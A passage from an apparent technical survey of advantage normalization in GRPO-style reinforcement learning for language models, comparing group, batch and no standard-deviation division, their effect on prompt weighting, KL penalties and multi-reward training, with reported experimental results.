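Evenly split groups have the largest coefficient under both rules, as Heckel and colleagues also point out, but division narrows the gap. It raises the coefficient of a group with one correct answer from 44 to 66 percent of an evenly split group's coefficient.

The confusion arises because "weight" can refer to two different multipliers. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient of the success probability by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is largest when p is near 0 or 1. But that gradient is itself p(1−p) times the contrast, so it is usually tiny for those prompts. The overall multiplier on the contrast is therefore √(p(1−p)), which peaks at p = 0.5.

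### A bias or a choice of objective

Most PPO code whitens advantages over the whole batch, which divides them all by the same number, whereas GRPO divides each question's advantages by the standard deviation of that question's rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because it gives more weight to questions whose responses nearly all get the same reward. They call the effect a "question-level difficulty bias" and drop the division in a variant named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

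Dr. GRPO removes a second normalization, which divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. Under that division, each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that it would in a 100-token wrong answer, which encourages long wrong answers. The paper's comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO changed both normalizations at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

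Their claim holds mathematically if the goal is average success. Without the division, GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's times a constant, and the gradient estimate is unbiased for that goal up to the same constant. But calling the effect of the division a "bias" assumes that average success is the right goal.

Davis and Recht treat it as one option among many. They show that several popular algorithms maximize the average of h(p) for some increasing function h:

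| Method | Approximate h(p) | Weight on a small rise in p | Weight at p = 0.05 relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | p | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2.3 |
| Dividing by the variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 1/(p(1−p)) | 5.3 |
| Training only on correct samples | log p | 1/p | 10 |

All four targets have the same optimum if the model can learn to solve every prompt, and they are equivalent when there is only one prompt. They differ when the model cannot solve every prompt or training stops early, because progress on one prompt may then come at the expense of another. Davis and Recht compare choosing a target to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions of p to p itself.

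Thrampoulidis and colleagues use the correspondence to adapt GRPO to a chosen target F(p). They multiply GRPO's advantages by F′(p̂)√(p̂(1−p̂)), where p̂ is the group's success rate. Existing GRPO code can thus train towards many other targets with one extra factor.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to choose step sizes. It treats the variance of a prompt's rewards as an estimate of how sharply the gradient changes for that prompt. When the variance is small, a larger step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the step larger. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, normalization speeds up convergence. This result is compatible with the objection by Liu and colleagues. If the model can eventually solve all the prompts, larger steps on the hard ones may only speed up training. But if improving on some prompts makes the model worse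 on others, the same steps change which prompts it ends up doing well on.

Division is harder to justify when a reward model supplies the scores. If a group's scores differ only by noise, division magnifies the noise, as advantage whitening does when no action is much better than another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues on these grounds that division helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

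### How much weight moves on real problems

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, they had the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. They assigned each problem the coefficient p(1−p) or √(p(1−p)) and computed what share of the total, which they call gradient mass, falls on each level of difficulty:

| Success rate | Without division | With division |
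|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

These figures apply in the limit of large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share of the extreme problems rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent. A group of eight seldom contains both right and wrong answers to an extreme problem, so much of the extra weight has no effect. A problem with a 50 percent success rate needs 11 responses to receive 95 percent of the large-group update on average, and one with a 5 percent success rate needs 69.

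The shares are based only on the coefficients. Bay and Yearick did not measure gradients in a language model, where the gradient contrast between right and wrong answers may be larger for some problems than for others.

The simulation gave each of 6,000 problems one parameter of its own. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without it. This is limited evidence for division, because the problems shared no parameters and so training on one could not interfere with another. If both runs used the same learning rate, division also made every step at least twice as large, since the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5.

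### Groups in which every answer gets the same mark

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is 0/0. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, define this advantage as 0, and code that adds a small constant to the divisor gets the same result. The group then contributes nothing to the policy gradient. Without the division, the advantage is still 0 because every reward equals the mean.

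The probability of a unanimous group is p^G + (1−p)^G. For groups of eight, it is 0.8 percent at p = 0.5, 66 percent at p = 0.05 and 92 percent at p = 0.01. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the success rates in Big-Math:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that give no signal | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

When they instead drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43 percent of the groups were all correct or all wrong. They describe 11.2 percent of the problems as giving no training signal at any group size because Llama solved them in none or all of its 64 attempts. That overstates the limit, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 percent has a 53 percent chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, and a larger group would sometimes contain a correct answer.

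DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), another variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more until the batch is full. If the code replaces them with mixed groups from other prompts, the average update grows but the balance between prompts stays the same, since the discarded groups contributed nothing. If it instead resamples the same prompt until a mixed group appears, hard prompts gain much more weight. At p = 0.01, only about one in 13 groups of eight responses is mixed, so such a prompt would count 13 times as much.

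*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, among the mixed groups that remain, the advantages are too low on average for prompts with p below 0.5 and too high for prompts with p above 0.5. This happens because a mixed group needs at least one correct answer, which raises the average success rate of the groups kept for a hard prompt.

For p = 0.05 and groups of eight, the mean success rate of mixed groups is 0.149. Compared with the exact advantages, 0.95 for a right answer and −0.05 for a wrong one, the averages without division are as follows:

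| Answer | Exact advantage | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | −0.044 | −0.145 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In this example, the shortfall comes almost entirely from including a response's own reward in the mean, which multiplies the average advantage by 7/8 for every prompt. Discarding unanimous groups has little effect on right answers, but it makes the average penalty for wrong answers about three times the exact value. When unanimous groups are included, their advantages of zero balance this exactly, so the average advantage of wrong answers over all groups is only −0.044.

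Yang and colleagues state that their result applies only to mixed groups and that the estimate is unbiased over all groups. Discarding unanimous groups therefore does not by itself distort the average update, but it does if the code resamples the same prompt or averages over only that prompt's mixed groups.

They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the effect. At p = 0.05, dividing the exact advantage of a right answer by the exact standard deviation gives 4.36. When both are estimated from groups of eight, the average result is 2.35 and the maximum is 2.65. Their remedy gives more weight to hard prompts, based on the model's recent success rate. Heckel and colleagues use weights that also penalize the answers in all-wrong groups, so that those groups produce an update.

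### What division does to the KL penalty

Instead of subtracting the KL penalty from the reward, as PPO for RLHF does, Shao and colleagues added it to the loss as a separate term, with a coefficient β of 0.04. The division therefore rescales the reward term and leaves the penalty alone. For a single prompt, the large-group objective is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[R]}{\sigma}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac1\sigma\left(\mathbb E[R]-\beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

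Dividing by σ makes the KL coefficient βσ in units of the original reward. It is 0.5β for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 0.22β for one with p = 0.05, so the policy can move further from the reference model on very easy and very hard prompts. The running standard deviation in PPO-max also changed the penalty over time, but equally for all prompts.

Mroueh analyzes an idealized version of GRPO in which each round finds the best policy for the current σ. That policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/(βσ)). If β = 1 and the reference model solves a prompt half of the time, the best policy without division solves it 73 percent of the time. With division, success rises to 88 percent in the first round, 96 in the second and 99 in the third, because each improvement shrinks σ and further weakens the penalty relative to the reward. At β = 0.04, the penalty is so weak that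 the policy almost always solves such a prompt with or without division.

When the penalty is strong, dividing by the standard deviation makes the best policy differ from the initial one by about the same amount on every prompt that the model sometimes solves. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between the two policies is then about 1/(2β²). With the original rewards it would be about p(1−p)/(2β²), so the policy would change most on prompts that the model solves half the time.

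These results assume an exact KL term, but GRPO estimates the divergence from samples. Vojnovic and Yun show that, once training has settled, the gradient of this estimate is essentially that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. This changes the formula for the best policy, but dividing by the standard deviation still changes the balance between reward and KL penalty for each prompt.

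When all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, because the model always or never solves it, the only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

Moving the penalty into the reward before standardizing would preserve its ratio to the reward within each prompt, but would cause other problems. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the KL gradient is then also multiplied by 1/√(p(1−p)), and that the divisor depends on β. If all eight answers are correct, the shaped rewards differ only in their KL deductions, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns trivial differences into full-sized advantages. *ARES* (2025) adds that a penalty in the reward makes the advantages noisier, whereas the gradient of a penalty in the loss is not multiplied by the advantage.

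The division also prevents emphasizing a prompt by scaling its rewards. If a correct answer to one question earns 2 points instead of 1, both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation double, so the advantages stay the same. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives three other ways to emphasize a prompt: multiplying the advantages after the division, dropping the division, or giving the prompt its own KL coefficient.

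## Experiments on group, batch and no division, 2025 to 2026

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards changes how much that prompt counts in training, but experiments are needed to tell whether this makes the trained model better. From 2025, several teams trained language models with this group division, with no division, and with division by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Some found that group division helps, and others found that it hurts. The largest controlled comparison found hardly any difference.

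### Four options

Take a batch with two prompts and eight responses to each, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model answers the easy prompt correctly seven times and the harder one four times. Four common rules give these advantages:

| Rule | Easy prompt, right | Easy prompt, wrong | Harder prompt, right | Harder prompt, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group deviation (GRPO) | 0.38 | −2.65 | 1 | −1 |
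| Group mean, batch deviation | 0.29 | −2.06 | 1.18 | −1.18 |
| Batch mean, batch deviation | 0.67 | −1.48 | 0.67 | −1.48 |
| Group mean only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls combining the group mean with the batch deviation "two-step normalization", because the code first subtracts each group's mean and then standardizes over the batch. Every prompt has the same divisor, so the advantages keep the same proportions as when only the mean is subtracted. A right answer to the harder prompt gets four times the advantage of a right answer to the easy one. GRPO reduces this ratio to 2.65. Dividing by the batch deviation therefore mostly changes the step size, and the objective is still average success.

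With a batch mean, a right answer gets the same advantage on every prompt. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't bias the gradient, but this baseline ignores how difficult each prompt is. In the example, responses to the easy prompt get an average advantage of +0.40 and responses to the harder one get −0.40. The effects of these offsets cancel over many samples, but they add noise to each update.

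*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a model to augment search queries and documents, and compared three of the rules. Subtracting the group mean alone worked best. With batch statistics, differences in query difficulty dominated the advantages and training had almost no effect. In one type of retrieval, the model trained this way did worse than having Qwen2.5-7B augment the text directly. The best method also included a separate rescaling step. Without it, the many irrelevant documents in each batch dominated the updates.

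Results also depend on which responses are used to compute the mean and standard deviation. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) samples many responses but trains only on the subset whose rewards vary most. On grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, computing the statistics from that subset worked better than using all the responses. If 2 of 16 answers are right and training keeps those 2 plus 2 wrong ones, statistics from all 16 give advantages of 2.65 and −0.38, so the update strongly reinforces the right answers but hardly discourages the wrong ones. The advantages become +1 and −1 when the statistics come from only the four kept answers.

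### The bias argument in REINFORCE++

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for batch statistics. Their basic method normalizes advantages with the batch mean and standard deviation, so it works even with one response per prompt. A variant for harder tasks, REINFORCE++ with baseline, subtracts the group mean first.

One objection to GRPO is that it computes a group's centred rewards and their standard deviation from the same few responses. The numerator and denominator of the advantage are therefore dependent, which biases the estimate. When the statistics are computed over a batch of 1,024 responses, each response has little influence on them, so the bias nearly vanishes.

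In the earlier example of a prompt solved 5 percent of the time, the bias lowered a right answer's average advantage from 4.36 to 2.35. But the bias is a weak argument against group division, because larger groups shrink it and yet move the target further from average success. The target changes because group division divides different prompts by different numbers, which would still happen if the code used the exact standard deviation for every prompt.

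No advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, so the advantage cannot explode when all the responses to a prompt get similar rewards, although Hu and colleagues also warn that it does. Group division can make the advantages from a negligible difference in reward as large as those from a substantial difference, but no larger.

Batch division can produce much larger advantages than group division. Suppose a batch has 128 groups of eight answers, and every answer is right except for one in each of six groups. The centred rewards then have a standard deviation of only 0.07 across the batch, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −12.2, compared with −2.65 under group division. Batch division keeps the mean squared advantage of the whole batch at 1, however few prompts still have answers with different rewards, while under group division it falls as more prompts are solved, because the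 answers to a solved prompt all have zero advantage.

Hu and colleagues report these results, in percent except for the Arena-Hard score:

| Training | Evaluation | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 20,000 general prompts, learned reward | Arena-Hard | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition | The same problems | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| | AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
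| | AIME 2025, 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Average over difficulty levels | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math base model, MATH problems | AIME 2024, eight attempts | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B using Python tools (REINFORCE++ with baseline) | Average over mathematics competitions | 22.6 | 24.1 |

These results are stronger evidence for the complete methods than for dividing by the batch standard deviation. The largest gap comes from training on only 30 problems. GRPO had nearly memorized them and REINFORCE++ had not, so the two runs were at different stages when they were compared. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have done as well as REINFORCE++ on new problems. In the Llama experiment, GRPO sampled four responses per prompt and REINFORCE++ only one. REINFORCE++ also stayed closer to the reference model, but it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward,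 whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. The variant in the tool-use experiment also estimates the KL term differently from GRPO.

Hu and colleagues recommend rewards of −1 and 1 over 0 and 1 for the version with a batch mean. Both choices would give the same advantages after standardization if there were no KL penalty. But rewards of −1 and 1 double the gap between right and wrong answers, which halves the relative strength of the penalty. This may be the real reason for the difference.

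### Easy problems and hard problems

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the mean and the standard deviation separately. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems, using PPO's clipped loss without a critic. Each batch had 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks.

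On the easy problems, responses soon became consistent and the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly. Training with batch standardization became unstable, and removing the division by the standard deviation improved both stability and accuracy. On the hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and the division made little difference.

The paper attributes the instability to the small standard deviation within each prompt's group, but the test removed division by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The −12.2 in the example above shows why dividing by the batch deviation is more dangerous on easy data. The experiment is therefore good evidence against batch division near convergence, but it provides little evidence about GRPO's division by the group deviation.

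In another comparison, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean and divided by either the group or the batch standard deviation. Dividing by the batch deviation gave higher accuracy with both base models. They attribute this to smaller gradients, but that explanation can hold only while success rates are moderate. In groups of eight, the smallest nonzero deviation is 0.33. The batch deviation falls below that when more than 87.5 percent or fewer than 12.5 percent of the answers are right, and dividing by it then gives larger advantages than dividing by the group deviation.

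They recommend subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Lite PPO, which combines this normalization with a loss that weights all tokens equally, beat GRPO and DAPO on average over the six benchmarks. The two comparisons do not show whether the combination is better than subtracting the mean alone on easy problems, where removing the division had helped.

### Comparisons that found little difference

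Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest of these experiments. They fitted a curve to each run's pass rate R on held-out problems as a function of the computation C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the pass rate the run approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain, and B measures how steeply the curve rises. These parameters distinguish a method that approaches a higher pass rate from one that only reaches the same level with less compute.

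"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (2025) compares dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, dividing them by the standard deviation across the batch, and not dividing them. The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 48 prompts and 16 responses per prompt in each batch. All three methods performed similarly, and the paper adopts the batch deviation because it was "theoretically sound and marginally better".

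Khatri and colleagues then built a recipe, ScaleRL, and reverted one choice at a time to its original setting, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs approached a similar pass rate and differed mainly in efficiency. Three identical ScaleRL runs gave an error margin of 0.02 for A. By comparison, 32-bit precision in the model's last layer had raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in the earlier tests. Hu and colleagues cite this study as finding batch normalization "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance", a stronger claim than Khatri and colleagues make about the direct comparison.

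*Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning models, compared minibatch normalization, group normalization and no normalization. It found that the choice had no significant effect on evaluation scores or on the growth of response length.

In a small experiment, Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on GSM8K for 80 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight responses per question. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs with different seeds, and standard GRPO reached 52.6 percent in one run. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so Dr. GRPO's lead is no larger than the variation between seeds. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's length normalization, so even a clear lead would not have isolated the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation.

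### Reward variance as a measure of curvature

The main argument for dividing by the group deviation is that larger steps are safe on prompts with a small reward variance. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* bases this argument on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. A function with curvature up to L allows a step size of about 1/L.

Let J be the probability of answering one question correctly and V = J(1−J) the variance of its reward. For a simplified policy, the paper proves two bounds:

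$$\|\nabla^2 J\|\le 4X^2V \ \text{ at the current parameters},\qquad \|\nabla^2 J\|\le \tfrac52X^2\sqrt V \ \text{ within a distance } \sqrt V/X$$

X is the largest size of the model's features across all questions. When V is small, the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so J is almost flat. Dividing by √V, the standard deviation, keeps the step inside the neighbourhood covered by the other bound. Dividing by V, as the bound at the current point might suggest, could take the step beyond the region where that bound is useful.

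Under further assumptions, division multiplies the paper's upper bound on the remaining gradient by C, which is 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps. Division therefore lowers the bound if that average is below 0.4. In the 1.5B runs, C ended at 0.28 on easy problems and 0.45 on hard ones. However, a lower upper bound does not prove faster learning. Part of the improvement comes from the step size, because at a standard deviation of 0.2 the proof allows steps twice as large with division as without it.

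The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interaction between questions. In practice, gradients from different questions were nearly independent at the start of training and became more coupled later. Estimated curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same checkpoint, which supports the basic idea but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

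The training experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models, eight responses per prompt and three seeds. The 1.5B runs had 64 prompts per batch and trained on GSM8K. The 7B runs had 16 prompts per batch. All three versions subtracted the group mean, and the table shows accuracy in percent with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Model and evaluation | Group deviation | Batch deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
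| 1.5B, GSM8K, easy problems | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.6 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K, hard problems | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 84.2 ± 1.5 |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |
| 7B, the training problems from MATH levels 1–5 | 85.9 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.6 | 86.1 ± 0.6 |

The 1.5B results are the best evidence for group division. The team tried five learning rates and trained all three versions with the one that worked best without division, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain the gain. The gap appeared between steps 100 and 300, when the success rates of different prompts had diverged.

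The 7B model already solved 68 percent of its training problems before reinforcement learning, so few prompts still gave a training signal, and those had similar success rates. The team also trained a 7B model on MATH levels 3–5 instead and tested it on another competition, AMC. There, group division finished about 2 points ahead of batch division and 6 points ahead of no division, with only one seed per method.

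The highest score in the three-seed 7B experiment, 87.1 percent, came from a fourth method, IS-GRPO. It draws each prompt with a probability proportional to its estimated standard deviation, then divides by the group deviation. In theory the two factors cancel, so the expected update points towards higher average success, as it does without division, and gives no extra weight to very hard or very easy prompts. IS-GRPO probably scored higher because it spends fewer responses on problems the model has already solved.

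### Noise in low-variance prompts

A small variance can mean that a larger step is safe, but it can also mean that the remaining differences in reward are mostly chance. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, analyse this for language-model agents that act over several turns. They split a response's reward into its expected value and random noise with variance ν². With K responses to a prompt, the mean squared error of the normalized gradient estimate is at least

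$$\frac1K\cdot\frac{\nu^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb E\|s\|^2$$

where V is the total variance of the prompt's rewards and s is the gradient of the response's log-probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that the noise grows in proportion to 1/V as the variance falls. That holds only if ν² stays fixed, and it cannot stay fixed indefinitely, because V includes the noise. The fraction ν²/V is the share of the variance that is due to chance, so it never exceeds 1. The bound does show a real problem: a prompt whose rewards differ only by chance can produce as large an update as one whose rewards reflect quality. Without division, this lower bound is proportional to ν² itself, so small noise has a small effect.

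If a checker always gives the same response the same score, ν² is 0 and the bound is uninformative. Hou simulated an unreliable checker by reversing 10 percent of its verdicts at random, which adds a noise variance of 0.09. By the same formula, this is 36 percent of the reward variance for a prompt that the model solves half the time, and 75 percent for one that it solves 5 percent of the time. Even so, GRPO's gain was 91 percent of its noise-free gain in one run and 106 percent in the other.

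GRPO's normalization does not fully remove the average effect of such errors, although Hou argues that it does because they only shift and scale the expected reward. The errors shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, but they do not shrink the standard deviation. In large groups, the gap after division therefore falls by 20 percent for the evenly balanced prompt and by half for the hard one, so random errors undo much of the extra weight that division gives to hard prompts. Averaging over many responses and Adam's rescaling are better explanations for the small loss.

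The training results in *RAGEN-2* contradict a simple case against division. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with eight prompts and 16 attempts each per batch, and recorded the highest success rate during training:

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
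| Countdown (number puzzles) | 95.7% | 96.5% |

FrozenLake has random moves, so Dr. GRPO should do better according to the noise argument. The opposite result may have occurred because the agent earns a reward only if it reaches the goal. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages about four times larger. Without this division, the fixed entropy bonus has more weight relative to the rare successes. The two methods also differ in length normalization, so the cause cannot be determined from this experiment.

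Wang and colleagues propose training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance. This raised GRPO's average by 3.7 points and Dr. GRPO's by 0.8. Dr. GRPO probably gained less because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so low-variance prompts already have less influence.

### Removing whitening from PPO

The arithmetic of whitening near the optimum implies that whitening should do more harm when a policy has less left to learn. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* provides a test of this with PPO-style training, which uses a critic and needs only one response per prompt. The team trained a 1.5B model on 1,460 mathematics problems the model could already solve, with 1,024 responses in each of 1,500 rounds. They had already replaced PPO's ratio limit with a limit on absolute changes in probability, and restricted the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards.

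Removing batch whitening left the training reward about the same but improved accuracy on AIME 2025. The range of the advantages grew during training with whitening and stayed small without it. This fits the prediction, since the model had nearly mastered its training problems and whitening kept producing large updates.

The team then added whitening back to the finished recipe and trained on about 40,300 problems. Results were only modestly worse, which the paper attributes to training not having converged. Its experiments with larger, 30-billion-parameter models changed whitening and the critic's range at the same time, so they do not isolate the effect of whitening.

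### Why the experiments disagree

Group size limits how much GRPO's division can do. With right-or-wrong rewards, the deviation of a mixed group of G responses lies between √(G−1)/G and about 0.5. Division can therefore change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most these factors:

| Responses per prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in relative weight | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

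Most of the experiments above used 8 or 16 responses per prompt, so even the extreme cases differ only moderately. The effect should be easier to detect with groups of 64, as in the original GRPO experiments. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size and saw almost no change, but this does not test that prediction, because ScaleRL divides by the batch's standard deviation rather than the group's.

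The factors in the table also arise only when prompts have very different success rates. If the mixed groups all have similar rates, each method divides them all by nearly the same number, and Adam removes most of that common factor. This can explain both the early overlap in the 1.5B experiment and the equal results in the 7B experiment with mostly solved problems.

Batch division is the most sensitive to how close training is to convergence. As more groups become unanimous, the batch deviation shrinks and the few remaining mixed groups get larger advantages. This matches the instability Liu and colleagues found on easy data and the benefit of removing whitening on 1,460 solvable problems. The *Magistral* recipe discards unanimous groups before it normalizes. In the earlier example, this would bring the advantage of a wrong answer back from −12.2 to −2.65, so batch division would behave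 almost like division by a constant.

Group and batch division also differ when rewards have several levels. Mistral's reward adds 0.1 when the model uses one language throughout. Suppose eight answers are correct but one of them mixes languages. Group division gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer among seven right ones. If the batch deviation is about 0.4, batch division gives it only about −0.2. This is a practical reason to divide by the batch deviation, even if average accuracy is similar.

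Model size alone explains little. Division made no difference for the 7B model that had already solved most of its problems, but it helped in another 7B run on harder problems. A cleaner experiment would match initial success rates across model sizes. It would also need more than two or three seeds, because many of the reported gaps are only 1 or 2 points.

### What released recipes use

Mistral and the ScaleRL team both chose to subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the minibatch or batch, although neither found a clear advantage in doing so. Both also remove groups from the loss when every response has the same reward. ScaleRL permanently drops prompts once the model has solved them at least 90 percent of the time, which removes many of the cases where the choice of divisor matters most.

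Batch whitening was still part of verl's standard PPO setup in mid-2026. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* started from the library's code of June 16, 2026, but removed the whitening, and it recommends leaving it out in general. For its group-based comparison, the paper used Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

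## Normalizing several rewards at once, 2026

Many training runs now combine several rewards for each response, such as rewards for answering correctly, using the required format, staying under a length limit and being safe. The code can add the rewards and apply GRPO's group normalization to the total, or normalize each reward within the group and then add the results. The two orders give different advantages and can favour different responses.

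### What adding first loses

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem with adding rewards before normalizing them. A group has two responses, each scored by two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, normalizing with the sample standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response meets both criteria instead of one. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

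Group normalization removes the size of the gap from a single reward too. Subtracting only the mean would preserve it, giving ±0.5 and ±1.

Adding the rewards before normalizing them also loses information about how a response earned its total. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train image-captioning models with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good language. They prove that, with this method, a caption's advantage depends only on its total if the other responses in the group stay fixed. An accurate but incomplete caption therefore gets the same advantage as a complete but less accurate one with the same total. Normalizing the rewards separately can give these two captions different advantages.

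The proof shows that the two orders give different results, but it doesn't show that adding first is a mistake. If the goal is to maximize the sum, two captions with the same sum are equally good, and GRPO treats them that way.

Separate normalization does not always distinguish such cases either. If three responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the normalized rewards are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, which cancel exactly with equal weights. Liu and colleagues give this example but state that their method produces nonzero advantages.

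### What normalizing first changes

Let R_k be reward k, with weight w_k, group mean μ_k and group standard deviation σ_k, and let σ_S be the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The two advantages are

$$A_{\text{add first}}=\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_S}(R_k-\mu_k),\qquad A_{\text{normalize first}}=\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}(R_k-\mu_k)$$

Suppose helpfulness rewards have a standard deviation of 2, safety rewards have one of 0.1, and both weights are 1. If the code adds the rewards before normalizing, a point of safety counts as much as a point of helpfulness, but helpfulness mostly decides which response scores higher because it varies 20 times as much. If the code normalizes each reward first, a point of helpfulness is worth 0.5 and a point of safety is worth 10. This makes safety 20 times as influential relative to helpfulness, with the same weights. The change is useful if the safety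 scores use smaller units, but harmful if the responses are about equally safe and the remaining differences are noise.

These effective weights change during training. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and four have the right format. A correct answer in the wrong format then ties with a wrong answer in the right format, whether the rewards are normalized before or after they are summed. Later, seven of the eight have the right format and still only four are correct. With separate normalization, the format reward contributes +0.38 or −2.65, while correctness contributes ±1. The correct answer in the wrong format gets −1.65, and a wrong answer in the right format gets −0.62. Although the stated weights are equal, the update therefore favours the wrong answer.

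For right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, the arcsine result for GRPO applies to each reward separately. Training then maximizes the average over prompts of

$$\sum_k w_k\cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$$

where p_k is the probability of meeting criterion k. On this scale, raising format compliance from 98 to 99 percent is worth about twice as much as raising accuracy from 50 to 52 percent.

Adding the rewards before normalizing keeps their chosen relative weights within each group, because they all share one divisor, but that divisor varies between groups. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) note in *CorrGRPO* that its square is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the rewards. Two rewards with standard deviations of 0.5 give a divisor of 1 if they always rise and fall together, and 0.71 if they are uncorrelated. The same difference in total reward therefore produces a larger update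 when the rewards are uncorrelated.

The shared divisor σ_S causes trouble when the weights change during training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, study a method that raises a penalty's weight for as long as the model breaks a limit. Suppose the task reward and the penalty are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. With weights of 1 and 1, dividing by σ_S gives each an effective weight of 0.71. Raising the penalty's weight to 3 makes the effective weights 0.32 for the task and 0.95 for the penalty, so most of the change comes from shrinking the task reward. The ratio of task to penalty weight is still 1 to 3 in that group, but prompts on which the penalty never varies keep their full task updates.

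Girgis and colleagues therefore normalize first, which made learning more stable in a grid world with lava and a battery to keep charged. They acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original objective.

### The GDPO algorithm

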